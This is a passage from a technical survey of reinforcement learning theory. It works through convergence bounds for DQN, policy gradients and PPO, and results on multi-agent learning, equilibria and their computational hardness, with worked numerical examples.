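after K rounds. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the second term starts near 40,000 and takes about 1,050 rounds to fall below 1.

The coefficient φ measures how well the data cover the situations that other policies could reach. In a game with 20 yes-or-no decisions, where every sequence of decisions leads to a different final position, a policy can reach a chosen position every time, while random play reaches it about once in a million games. Data from random play therefore contain very little information about that position, and φ is large. When some policy can reach a position that never appears in the data, φ can be infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

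DQN departs from these assumptions in two ways. It collects data with its own changing policy, so the quality of the coverage isn't known in advance. It also takes only a few gradient steps before its data change again, whereas the theorem assumes that each round finds the best-fitting network. Li and colleagues describe the second gap as common in this type of analysis, and their proof avoids it by allowing a single gradient step per target.

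### Layer normalisation and a penalty on the weights

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2025), Matteo Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning can converge off-policy, without a target network or a store of past transitions, if the network uses layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights. Layer normalisation rescales the activity of a hidden layer to a standard size for every input. The proof also requires wide layers, which keep the effects of nonlinearity small.

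The two-state example of the deadly triad shows why normalisation helps. Its states have features 1 and 2, and with γ = 0.9 each update from state 1 multiplies the weight by 1.08. Normalising both features to size 1 changes this factor to 0.99, so the estimates shrink towards the correct value of zero.

With several features, normalisation limits the instability but may not remove it. Suppose a small change in the weights alters the value of the current state by a and the value of the next state by b. The average update amplifies that change at a rate proportional to γab − a², which is at most γ²b²/4. If all features have length 1 or less, a weight change of length 1 cannot make b larger than 1, so at γ = 0.99 the rate is at most 0.245. A penalty of that strength can cancel the amplification. Without normalisation, b has no upper limit, and no single penalty would work for every network.

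As in linear Q-learning, however, the penalty distorts the estimated value. In the one-state problem with a reward of 1 at every step, a penalty of 0.245 would reduce the estimate from 100 to about 3.9. Even so, this assumption is closer to practice than near-infinite width or perfect coverage, since layer normalisation is common and adds little computation.

### Policy gradients

With exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy gradient method raises the expected return at every step, so it cannot diverge as TD learning can. It could still stop at a poor policy or improve too slowly to be useful. In 2019 Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proved that it converges to an optimal policy for tabular softmax policies if every state has some chance of being the starting state. These policies have one parameter for every state-action pair and choose each action with probability proportional to the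 exponential of its parameter. In 2020 Jincheng Mei and colleagues proved that the gap between the policy's expected return and the optimal return shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

The constant in Mei's result depends on the lowest probability that the policy ever gives to an optimal action. In the Mars rover example, the gradient is 4.1p(1 − p), where p is the probability of driving left, so it is tiny when p is near zero. With a step size of 0.1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 260 steps. Raising it to 0.5 takes about 2,500 steps from 0.001 and about 24,000 from 0.0001. When p is near zero, an agent that has to estimate the gradient from its own play has the further problem that it rarely tries the better action.

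A policy that starts with equal probabilities can still run into this trouble. Gen Li and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems with three actions per state in which the number of steps grows doubly exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). In these problems, the best action in one state looks bad until the agent has learned what to do in later states. Until then, the probability of that action falls, and the longer this goes on, the longer the recovery takes. Such delays can build up quickly. For example, if the first state took 10 steps and each later state took the square of the previous number, five states would need 10, 100, 10,000, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps. The lower bound holds even with exact gradients, so more data would not help.

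The natural policy gradient avoids this trap by rescaling the update so that it no longer shrinks when an action is rare. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, in the tabular case with rewards between 0 and 1, its return after T updates is within 2/((1 − γ)²T) of the best possible. At γ = 0.99, it is within 1 of the best return after 20,000 updates, however many states there are. The proof assumes the agent knows the exact Q-values of its current policy in every state. With a network, errors in those values and poor coverage add terms to the bound.

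Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the most widely used policy gradient method. It takes several gradient steps on each batch of data but clips the objective so that large changes to the policy bring no extra benefit. With the usual clipping setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase in the probability of a good action once that probability has gone from 0.5 to 0.6, or from 0.01 to 0.012. The probability can still rise further, because clipping doesn't impose a hard limit.

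Theorists have proved three main kinds of result for PPO:

- Boyi Liu and colleagues (2019) proved convergence to an optimal policy for a variant that replaces clipping with a penalty and uses very wide networks.
- Nai-Chieh Huang and colleagues (2024) proved global convergence for a variant with a modified form of clipping. With neural networks, their rate applies to the best policy found during training, which need not be the last one.
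- Ruinan Jin and colleagues (2024) proved that PPO with clipping converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The policy there may be far from optimal.

None of these results shows that PPO ends with a good policy when run as it normally is, with a network of ordinary size and estimates from limited data.

### Two bounds worked out at γ = 0.99

PPO is a simplified successor to trust region policy optimisation, which Schulman and colleagues derived in 2015 from a guarantee about a single policy update. The guarantee covers neural networks because it depends only on the old and new policies. It compares the new policy's true expected return J with a prediction L, which assumes that the agent will visit the same states as before:

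J(new) ≥ L(new) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] α².

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the average Q-value under the old policy, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The policy change α is the most probability that the new policy shifts between actions in any state. The penalty is needed because new actions lead to new states, where the old advantages may no longer be accurate.

At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 39,600εα². A change of size α can raise the predicted return by at most 200εα, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below 200/39,600, or about 0.005. The best guaranteed gain from one update is about 0.25ε, at α = 0.0025. PPO's clipping allows the probability of one of two actions to change from 0.5 to 0.6, which gives α = 0.1. The predicted gain is then at most 20ε and the penalty is 396ε. With ε = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, but the bound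 guarantees only that the return will not fall by more than 376.

A bound like this is true but vacuous, meaning that it would hold for any policy. It does not imply that the update is harmful. Schulman and colleagues noted that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small in practice, and they replaced it with an experimentally chosen limit on the policy change.

The second bound concerns approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and switching to the greedy policy for those estimates. Dimitri Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed in 1996 that if every estimate is within ε of the correct value, the policies eventually stay within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of optimal. Each round multiplies the existing shortfall by at most γ and adds at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, each round adds at most 1.98, and the bound is 198. This is again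 vacuous because the largest possible return is 100, even though the estimation error is at most 0.01% of that maximum.

| γ | Largest possible return | Trust-region coefficient | Policy iteration bound for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 360ε | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 39,600ε | 198 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,996,000ε | 19,980 |

The policy iteration bound is informative at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a return within 1 of the best would require every estimate to be accurate to about 0.00005. Bruno Scherrer and Boris Lesner showed in 2012 that no proof can improve the bound in general, because the loss reaches it in some problems. Predicting a better result therefore requires knowing more about the specific problem.

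### When a good representation is not enough

Simon Du and colleagues proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) that learning can remain hard even after a network has found good features. Their argument uses a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step and only one of the final positions gives a reward of 1. With 20 steps there are about a million final positions.

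Each position can be given a vector of about 5,600 features, with Euclidean length 1, such that any two vectors have an inner product of at most 0.1 in absolute value. If the weights equal the features of the rewarded position, the linear formula assigns 1 to that position and at most 0.1 in absolute value to every other. A separate set of weights can do the same for each earlier step. The features can therefore represent the Q-values to within 0.1, wherever the reward is. But an agent that doesn't know the reward's location receives only zeros until it finds the rewarded position, which takes about half a million attempts on average. With 40 steps, the number of features needed only doubles, while the expected number of attempts rises to about half a trillion.

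This construction needs a small approximation error, but removing the error does not solve the general problem. Gellért Weisz, Philip Amortila and Csaba Szepesvári (2021) constructed problems with very large numbers of actions in which the features represent the optimal Q-values exactly and the agent can use a simulator to try any action in any state. The agent still needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of features or the number of steps, whichever is smaller. In ordinary regression without noise, d suitable examples would determine d weights, but a reinforcement learning agent cannot observe an optimal Q-value directly, because that value depends on later actions that the agent has yet to learn.

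These lower bounds apply to every algorithm, including any future method for training neural networks, so a theorem can guarantee efficient learning only if its assumptions exclude such problems. Fan and colleagues exclude them through φ, and Li and colleagues through transitions that are always close to uniform. Chi Jin and colleagues (2020) assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, under which the number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of features and steps. Applying one of these guarantees to a trained network requires checking that the environment meets the corresponding condition, which cannot be determined from the network alone.

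## Proofs for several agents in small games

The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning assumes a fixed environment, and adding a second learner violates that assumption even when each agent has only two actions. Most positive results for several agents either guarantee something weaker than a Nash equilibrium or apply only to special classes of game. Impossibility and hardness theorems partly explain why, but each is narrower than the general claim that learning cannot reach equilibrium.

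### No-regret learning

Several simple algorithms ensure that an agent's average regret, measured against its best fixed action, falls to zero in the long run, whatever the other agents do. Multiplicative weights, for example, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(ηR), where R is the total reward the action would have earned so far and η is a step size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η is tuned to the number of rounds T, the average regret with A actions is at most √(ln A / 2T). After 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.006 for two actions and 0.019 for 1,000 actions. The agent has to know what each alternative would have earned. If it sees only its own reward, the standard bounds grow with √A, so they are much weaker for large action sets.

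If every agent's average regret over T rounds is at most ε, the joint actions they played form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in any game and for any number of agents. Suppose one of the T joint actions is drawn uniformly at random and every agent plays its part in it. Each agent's expected reward is then its average reward over the T rounds. An agent that committed to a fixed action before the draw, while the others still played their parts, would earn at most ε more in expectation.

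In two-player zero-sum games, the same fact gives a Nash equilibrium. Let v be player 1's average reward, so that player 2's is −v. No fixed action would have earned player 1 more than v + ε against player 2's moves, so no opponent can expect more than v + ε against player 2's average strategy. By the same reasoning, player 1's average strategy guarantees at least v − ε. The two average strategies are therefore within 2ε of a Nash equilibrium, and the players can randomise separately without harm, unlike in Chicken.

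An agent can also aim for a stronger property, no swap regret. It then compares what it earned with what it would have earned by always replacing one action with another, for instance by swerving every time it had stayed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that if all agents have no swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating from its recommended action, even after seeing the recommendation. A general construction turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

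### Potential games

The policies themselves can converge when the game has a potential, a single function for all agents. Whenever one agent alone changes its policy, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's expected reward. One example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
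|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

The potential is −1 if both hunt stag, −2 if they choose differently and 0 if both hunt hare. If player 1 switches from stag to hare while player 2 hunts stag, player 1's reward falls from 4 to 3 and the potential falls from −1 to −2. Whenever one player switches, that player's reward and the potential change by the same amount, so separate gradient steps by the two players add up to gradient ascent on the potential. With small steps the potential keeps rising, so the players cannot cycle.

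Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) extended this to stochastic games in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. They proved that independent policy gradient converges to Nash equilibrium policies in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. The potential must track each agent's whole discounted return, so the condition is hard to check one state at a time. Because actions also affect which states come next, a game can fail the condition even if the rewards in every state form a potential game. It can also satisfy the condition when the rewards in some states are zero-sum.

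Agents can converge to the worse equilibrium. If player 2 hunts stag with probability q, player 1 expects 4q + (1 − q) from stag and 3 from hare, so it moves towards stag only if q exceeds 2/3. Two players who each start with a probability of 1/2 of hunting stag both move towards hare and end with 3 each instead of 4.

### Value-based methods for stochastic games

Michael Littman introduced minimax-Q for two-player zero-sum stochastic games in 1994. The agent stores a Q-value for every state and pair of actions. In the next state, these Q-values define a zero-sum game, and the agent uses the value of that game in its update target instead of the maximum over its own actions. It can compute this value by linear programming.

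The contraction argument for Q-learning carries over. If every entry in a table of rewards changes by at most e, the expected reward of every pair of strategies changes by at most e, and so does the value of the game. The exact update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The target doesn't depend on the opponent's current policy, so the argument holds whether or not the opponent is learning. With suitable step sizes, the Q-values converge if the players try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often. The agent can't ensure this alone, because an opponent may never try some of its actions. The resulting policy is also cautious. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each action a third of the time, so it earns zero on average even against someone who always plays rock.

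Junling Hu and Michael Wellman developed Nash-Q for general-sum games. It uses the agents' rewards at a Nash equilibrium of the next state's game as its targets. These rewards often depend on which equilibrium is chosen. In Chicken, driver 1 can get 7, 2 or 4.67. A tiny change in the Q-values can also remove an equilibrium and make the target jump, so the contraction argument no longer works.

Hu and Wellman's 2003 proof restores it under a strict condition on the games that the estimated Q-values define during learning. Either every such game must have a joint action that gives all agents their highest possible reward, or every one must have an equilibrium at which no agent would lose if others deviated. Chicken satisfies neither alternative, because no joint action gives both drivers 7, and at each equilibrium one driver could hurt the other by deviating. The condition applies to the estimates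 at every stage of training, so knowing the true game is not enough to verify it.

Better estimates cannot always solve the problem. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues showed in 2005 that two games, each with two states and two agents who take turns, can have the same equilibrium Q-values but different equilibrium policies. As Garrido-Merchán points out, no algorithm that computes a stationary policy from the Q-values alone can find an equilibrium policy in both games.

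### V-learning

*V-Learning* (2021) avoids these difficulties by aiming for a coarse correlated equilibrium in games with a fixed number of steps, H. For every state and step, each agent keeps one estimated value and a separate no-regret learner that chooses among the agent's own actions. After each move, the agent adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state. It gives this sum to the learner and also moves the current state's value towards it, with a bonus that encourages exploration.

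The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At the last step, each state is an ordinary repeated game, so no-regret play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The average rewards at that step provide targets for the step before, which then resembles a repeated game too. Because the agents learn all steps at once, the targets for earlier steps keep changing, but no-regret learners can handle changing rewards.

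The main advantage of V-learning is that no agent needs a table of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, but the amount of data V-learning needs depends on the largest number of actions available to any one agent, which here is five. However, the final policy depends on the history of play, and the agents need a shared source of randomness to carry it out.

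*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) gives an algorithm whose final policy depends only on the state and the step number. With H steps per episode, S states, at most A actions per agent and a permitted error of ε, it needs a number of episodes at most proportional to H¹⁰S³A/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors. For ten steps, ten states, five actions and an error of a tenth of the largest return, this is about 5 × 10¹³. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cites a later bound for agents that can query a simulator at any state. For ten agents in the same example, it comes to about five million samples. Both figures are upper bounds with constants omitted, but comparing them shows how much the guaranteed amount of data can depend on exploration and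 the method of proof.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin.

Let player 1 choose heads with probability 1/2 + x and player 2 with probability 1/2 + y. Player 1's expected reward is then 4xy, and player 2's is −4xy. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the new deviations are

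x′ = x + 4ηy and y′ = y − 4ηx.

When these are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²).

The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows at every step, however small η is. At η = 0.01, it grows by a factor of 1.0016 per step, or about 4.9 over 1,000 steps. If player 1 starts with a 60% chance of heads and player 2 with 50%, their probabilities circle the equilibrium about once every 157 steps, and the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.22 in 1,000 steps. After roughly 2,000 steps, one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. If the players clip their probabilities to stay within this range, they keep circling at a distance of about one half.

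A smaller step size slows the growth. With η = 0.001, the players need 10,000 steps to travel as far around, and the squared distance grows by 17%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, they would circle at a constant distance.

The averages nevertheless converge. Player 1's update can be written as y = (x′ − x)/4η. When one adds this up over T steps, the intermediate values of x cancel, and the average of y is

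(final x − initial x) / 4ηT.

The numerator stays bounded while the denominator grows. In the example, after 1,000 steps the average of y is within 0.01 of zero, although y has reached about 0.2 in each direction. A similar identity holds for x. Once the players hit the boundary, the identity no longer holds exactly, but a standard regret bound for gradient steps still applies. With η fixed at 0.01, the bound guarantees that each player's average regret eventually falls to 0.02 or less. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, this average goes to zero.

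Other algorithms behave the same way. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to the opponent's past frequencies. Garrido-Merchán ran it for 20,000 rounds of matching pennies, and both players' overall frequency of heads was 0.5025. Yet the current policy picks one side with certainty, so an opponent who knew it could win every time. With multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, player 1's probability of playing rock drifted from 0.4 to 0.138 over 2,000 steps as the players moved away from equilibrium.

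A modified update, called extragradient, can make the current policies converge. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from the original point. In matching pennies, each update multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴, so 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 reduce it to about a fifth of its initial value. Extragradient converges in zero-sum games more generally, but the proof assumes both players use it.

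### Limits on reaching a Nash equilibrium

Zero-sum and potential games have special structure. For games in general, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's update can depend on its own rewards and everyone's behaviour but not on the other agents' reward functions. The theorem covers rules that run in continuous time, are smooth and deterministic, and depend only on the current strategies.

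A variant of matching pennies shows why. If player 2's prize for playing tails against heads rises from 1 to 2, player 1's equilibrium probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the value that now makes player 2 indifferent. Player 2's equilibrium probability stays at 0.5, where player 1 earns zero on average from either action. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must adjust player 1's play in the same way in both. For both equilibria to be rest points, the rule must leave player 1's probability unchanged at 0.5 and at 0.4 when player 2 plays heads half the time. Varying the prize extends this to every nearby probability, so the rule cannot correct player 1's own deviations. The same is true of player 2. Near the equilibrium, each player can therefore respond only to the other's deviation, which can make play circle the equilibrium or move away from it but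 not converge steadily.

Rules with memory can avoid this obstacle. Under one such rule, a player keeps a running average z of each action's payoff p and chooses actions based on p + k(p − z) for some positive k. If a payoff has been rising, the player acts as though it will rise further. Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan showed in 2005 that such a rule can converge in Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample.

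Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied this approach for gradient-based rules in games built from pairwise interactions. They showed that for every isolated equilibrium in which all players randomise over all their actions, some rule with extra memory converges to it from nearby starting points. But every such rule fails to reach the equilibrium of some game that has only one. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended the positive result to general finite games and to players who see only the rewards they receive. They also constructed pairs of games for which any rule that learns the equilibrium of one game cannot learn the equilibrium of the other. A designer who knows the game can therefore choose a rule that works locally, but no rule of this type works for all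 games.

Randomness also helps. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that an uncoupled rule with a memory of two rounds can make play converge to a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each player sticks to a single action, whenever the game has one. Under rules of this kind, dissatisfied players keep picking new actions at random until everyone is satisfied at once, which can take a very long time in a large game.

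*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) proved that no uncoupled rule can always avoid such delays. Each player initially knows only its own rewards, so the players' moves must convey enough information about those rewards to locate an equilibrium. With n players and two actions each, some games require at least 2^(cn) rounds to reach even an approximate equilibrium, where c is a positive constant. The result applies even to rules with randomness and unlimited memory, and does not depend on unproved assumptions about computing.

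The result is weak for small games. If c were 0.01, for example, 1,000 players would need about 1,000 rounds, while 3,000 would need about a billion. With two players, the lower bound grows only polynomially with the number of actions. Correlated equilibria are much easier to find, since the communication required grows only polynomially with the number of players.

### A topological obstacle or a computational one?

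Convergence can fail even when rules are not required to be uncoupled. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which no continuous, deterministic rule without memory converges to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point, even if the rule has full knowledge of everyone's rewards.

The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all strategy pairs has no holes. A continuous rule therefore cannot bring every strategy pair to the loop in a stable way, just as one cannot shrink a disc onto its rim without tearing it. A version of the theorem also holds for approximate equilibria, with errors of up to about 0.09 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it covers a range of games near the original.

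Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, object in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this counterexample is too special. The game is degenerate, meaning it has unusual ties between rewards that almost any small change would break. The theorem also requires stable convergence to a whole connected set of equilibria. If each starting point only has to lead to some equilibrium, a trivial rule succeeds in every game by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it. This rule also reaches an approximate equilibrium in the nearby games, so the theorem about approximate equilibria must likewise depend on the stricter kind of convergence.

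The trivial rule is useless in practice because it requires finding an equilibrium before taking the first step. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because a path that starts at a known point in a huge network must end somewhere else, but following that path may take exponentially many steps. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most computer scientists believe, without proof, that no efficient algorithm solves them.

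Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the real obstacle is computational. They propose that if some rule converged to a Nash equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were efficient to compute, every problem in PPAD would have an efficient algorithm. The conjecture does not follow directly from the hardness of finding equilibria, because the rule might need exponentially many steps. They showed that two families of convergent rules are hard to compute under standard assumptions, but the general conjecture remains open. They also showed that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

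### The hardness of stationary equilibria

Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games, but Daskalakis and colleagues proved that they are hard to compute in stochastic games if the policy must be stationary, meaning that it uses the same action probabilities every time the players visit a state. A policy table indexed only by state is stationary.

The problem is hard even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium is no easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. The proof constructs a game that simulates a circuit. In each state a player chooses between two actions, and the probability of one of them represents a value in the circuit. The rewards are set so that the players are in equilibrium only if every gate has the correct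 output, up to a small error. Finding an equilibrium therefore solves a PPAD-complete problem about circuits.

The strength of the result depends on where the players must be in equilibrium. If no player may gain more than a small constant by deviating, whichever state the game starts in, the problem is PPAD-hard. If this must hold only on average over the starting states, Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness for an error inversely proportional to the number of states. For a constant error, their proof relies on an unproved conjecture about PPAD.

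Finding an equilibrium remains hard without turn-taking, even though the players can then correlate their actions. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) reports that the problem is still PPAD-complete when both players affect the rewards in a state but only one controls the transitions.

When the rewards and transition probabilities are known, letting the policy depend on the step number removes the difficulty. With γ = 1/2, steps after the tenth carry only about 0.1% of the total weight, so one can ignore them, solve a one-shot game for each state at step ten, and work backwards to step one. This gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but the players may have to act differently on successive visits to the same state. The hardness theorem also concerns the worst case, so nobody can expect an efficient method that works for every game,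 but an algorithm may still find stationary equilibria quickly in the games that matter to its users.

### What convergence to equilibrium leaves open

Even where a convergence theorem applies, it may not establish what rewards the players will get. In zero-sum games, each player's expected reward is the same in every Nash equilibrium, but in other games, such as the stag hunt, rewards can differ between equilibria, and the starting policies can determine which one the players reach.

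Continued exploration can make the starting point irrelevant without improving the result. In log-linear learning, one player at a time revises its choice and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the action's reward against the other player's current action. A larger β means fewer mistakes. Garrido-Merchán calculated that in the stag hunt with β = 2, both players hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt stag 12%. With β = 10, both hunt hare more than 99.9% of the time. Hunting hare is safer if the partner makes a mistake, so noisy learning leads to it more often, even though both players would earn more by hunting stag together.

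Repetition can add further equilibria if players remember past rounds. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium. If γ is at least 1/2, so is cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever. At γ = 1/2, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.5) = 6, and defecting is worth the same, because the defector gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Two pairs of agents could therefore both be in equilibrium while one pair earns three times as much as the other.

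Coarse correlated equilibria allow still more outcomes. Suppose two friends each choose one of two cafés and whether to walk or take a taxi, which costs 0.1. Meeting is worth 1 to each of them. Walking is better than taking a taxi to the same café, so both taxi options are strictly dominated. Now suppose a signal sends both friends by taxi to the same randomly chosen café, so each expects 0.9. A friend who ignores the signal and always walks to one café meets the other only half the time and expects 0.5. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although both friends use a dominated action every time. Measuring swap regret would reveal the mistake, because each friend would gain 0.1 a round by replacing every taxi ride with a walk to the same café.

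A particular algorithm may rule out behaviour that the general theorem allows. With multiplicative weights and η = 0.1, after 1,000 rounds each taxi option is at most e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.005%) as likely as the corresponding walk. Some games also have bounds that hold whichever equilibrium the agents approach. For example, Tim Roughgarden's work shows that in congestion games where each road's delay rises linearly with its number of users, no-regret play produces an average total delay of at most 2.5 times the minimum. Such a bound can help predict total delay without knowing which routes drivers will take.

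## Why the proofs fail when neural networks and several agents are combined

Most of the positive results so far depend on an operator with a fixed target, a quantity that improves at every update, or regret that falls to zero. Adding a second learner removes some of these properties, and using a neural network removes others. Theorists can often work around the losses from one change, but many of the workarounds rely on something the other change removes. It is harder to settle whether the combination does more harm than the two changes do separately, because there is a proof for some tasks but only a plausible argument for others.

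### An environment that moves

Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ in state s while the other agents take the joint action b with probability π₋ᵢ(b | s). From agent i's point of view, the probability of reaching state s′ is an average over what the others might do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ_b π₋ᵢ(b | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, b).

Its effective reward is averaged in the same way. The rules of the game, P, stay fixed, but the weights π₋ᵢ change whenever another agent updates its policy. Garrido-Merchán points out that an independent learner faces a true Markov decision process if the others keep their policies fixed, but not if they are learning too.

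The contraction proof for Q-learning can be used to calculate how much the other agents' policies can change before the error bound becomes useless. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the other agents shift a probability of c from some joint actions to others. Agent i's optimal Q-values can then change by up to c/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000c at γ = 0.99. If c = 0.0001, they can change by up to 1. If this happens at every application of the Bellman operator, the bound on the error settles at 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which is the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. To keep the bound at 1, the other agents can shift a probability of at most one millionth each time.

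One fix is therefore to slow the other agents down, or to freeze them while one agent learns. With tables, freezing the others gives the learning agent an ordinary single-agent problem, which Q-learning solves. With a neural network, even that problem has no general convergence guarantee. Slowing the others down is also harder, because a small change to a network's weights can change its greedy action in many states at once. Even perfect learners may cycle through the same strategies when they take turns learning. Eugene Vinitsky's lecture *What's happening in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each. The best response is to play rock every time, the best response to that is to play paper every time, and the next is to play scissors every time, which leads back to rock.

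Another repair is to treat the other agents' parameters as part of the state. This restores the Markov property, because the next state again depends only on the current one. But two partners with 10,000 weights each would add 20,000 numbers to the state, which is too many for a table. The agent would almost never see the same state twice, whereas the tabular proof requires it to try every action in every state infinitely often.

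### Stored data that go out of date

DQN uses experience replay, which stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. This stabilizes training for a single neural learner because successive updates no longer come from consecutive transitions. With several learners, the stored transitions can be outdated because the other agents have since changed their behaviour.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B and receive a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The partner has chosen A 90% of the time, so the data in the agent's replay memory give A a value of 0.9 and B a value of 0.1. The partner then switches to choosing A only 10% of the time, and the true values become 0.1 and 0.9. If the agent tries both actions equally often, the values estimated from its memory are 0.9 − 0.8f for A and 0.1 + 0.8f for B, where f is the share of the memory that new data have replaced. The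 agent prefers the wrong action until f reaches one half. With a memory of a million transitions, as in DQN, that takes 500,000 steps, during which the partner may well change again.

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes two remedies. The first is importance sampling, which weights each stored transition by the probability that the partner would take the same action now, divided by the probability when the transition was stored. In the example, past matches on A get a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and past mismatches get 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted average reward for A is 0.9 × 1/9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 × 0 = 0.1, the correct value. However, the agent has to know both probabilities, and the uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, by the usual measure, to about an eighth of the number of stored transitions. With four partners who have all changed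 in this way, a million stored transitions are equivalent to about 230 fresh ones.

Importance sampling can also destabilise a learner that uses function approximation, as the two-state example of the deadly triad shows. The approximator gives states 1 and 2 the values w and 2w, all rewards are zero and γ = 0.9. Here, each episode starts in state 1 and moves to state 2, where a partner decides at every step whether to end it.

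- The old partner ended it nine times in ten, so state 1 makes up about 47% of the stored data. Learning from these data without weights shrinks w towards the correct value of zero.
- The new partner never ends the episode. Fresh data from this partner would come almost entirely from state 2 and would also shrink w.
- Weighting the old data to match the new partner gives a weight of 10 to each step on which the episode continued and 0 to each step on which it ended. An average update from state 1 then raises w in proportion to 0.8, and one from state 2 lowers it in proportion to 0.4. Since state 1 supplies more than a third of the data, w grows without limit on average.

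The weights correct for the partner's choices but not for how often each state appears, so they turn harmless on-policy data into off-policy data. They would do no such harm if the values were stored in a table. The agent could also correct the state frequencies by multiplying the ratios along each episode, but the product reaches a million after six continued steps.

The other remedy adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input that indicates how old each transition is, so a single network can learn different values for the partner's earlier and later behaviour. The paper reports that both remedies worked in a test on small StarCraft battles, but neither has a convergence proof for neural networks.

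Many algorithms instead give the Q-function every agent's action during training and let each agent's policy use only its own observations. Vinitsky explains that this makes the transitions Markovian again, since P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) doesn't depend on any agent's policy. A stored transition therefore still shows correctly what that joint action does. But the joint action's long-term value depends on how the agents will act later, so the Q-function's training target keeps changing as they learn. Including every agent's action also makes the Q-function much larger.

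### Too many joint actions for a table

Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵, or 100,000, joint actions, and ten such agents have ten billion. With five agents and 1,000 states, a table of joint Q-values has 100 million entries. If all entries are visited equally often, Chen and Maguluri's bound for tabular Q-learning grows with the cube of the number of entries, so going from ten actions to 100,000 multiplies the bound by 10¹².

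Independent learners avoid this growth because each needs only ten entries per state, but each then faces a non-stationary environment, which changes as the other agents learn. A joint table keeps the environment fixed but soon grows so large that it has to be replaced with function approximation.

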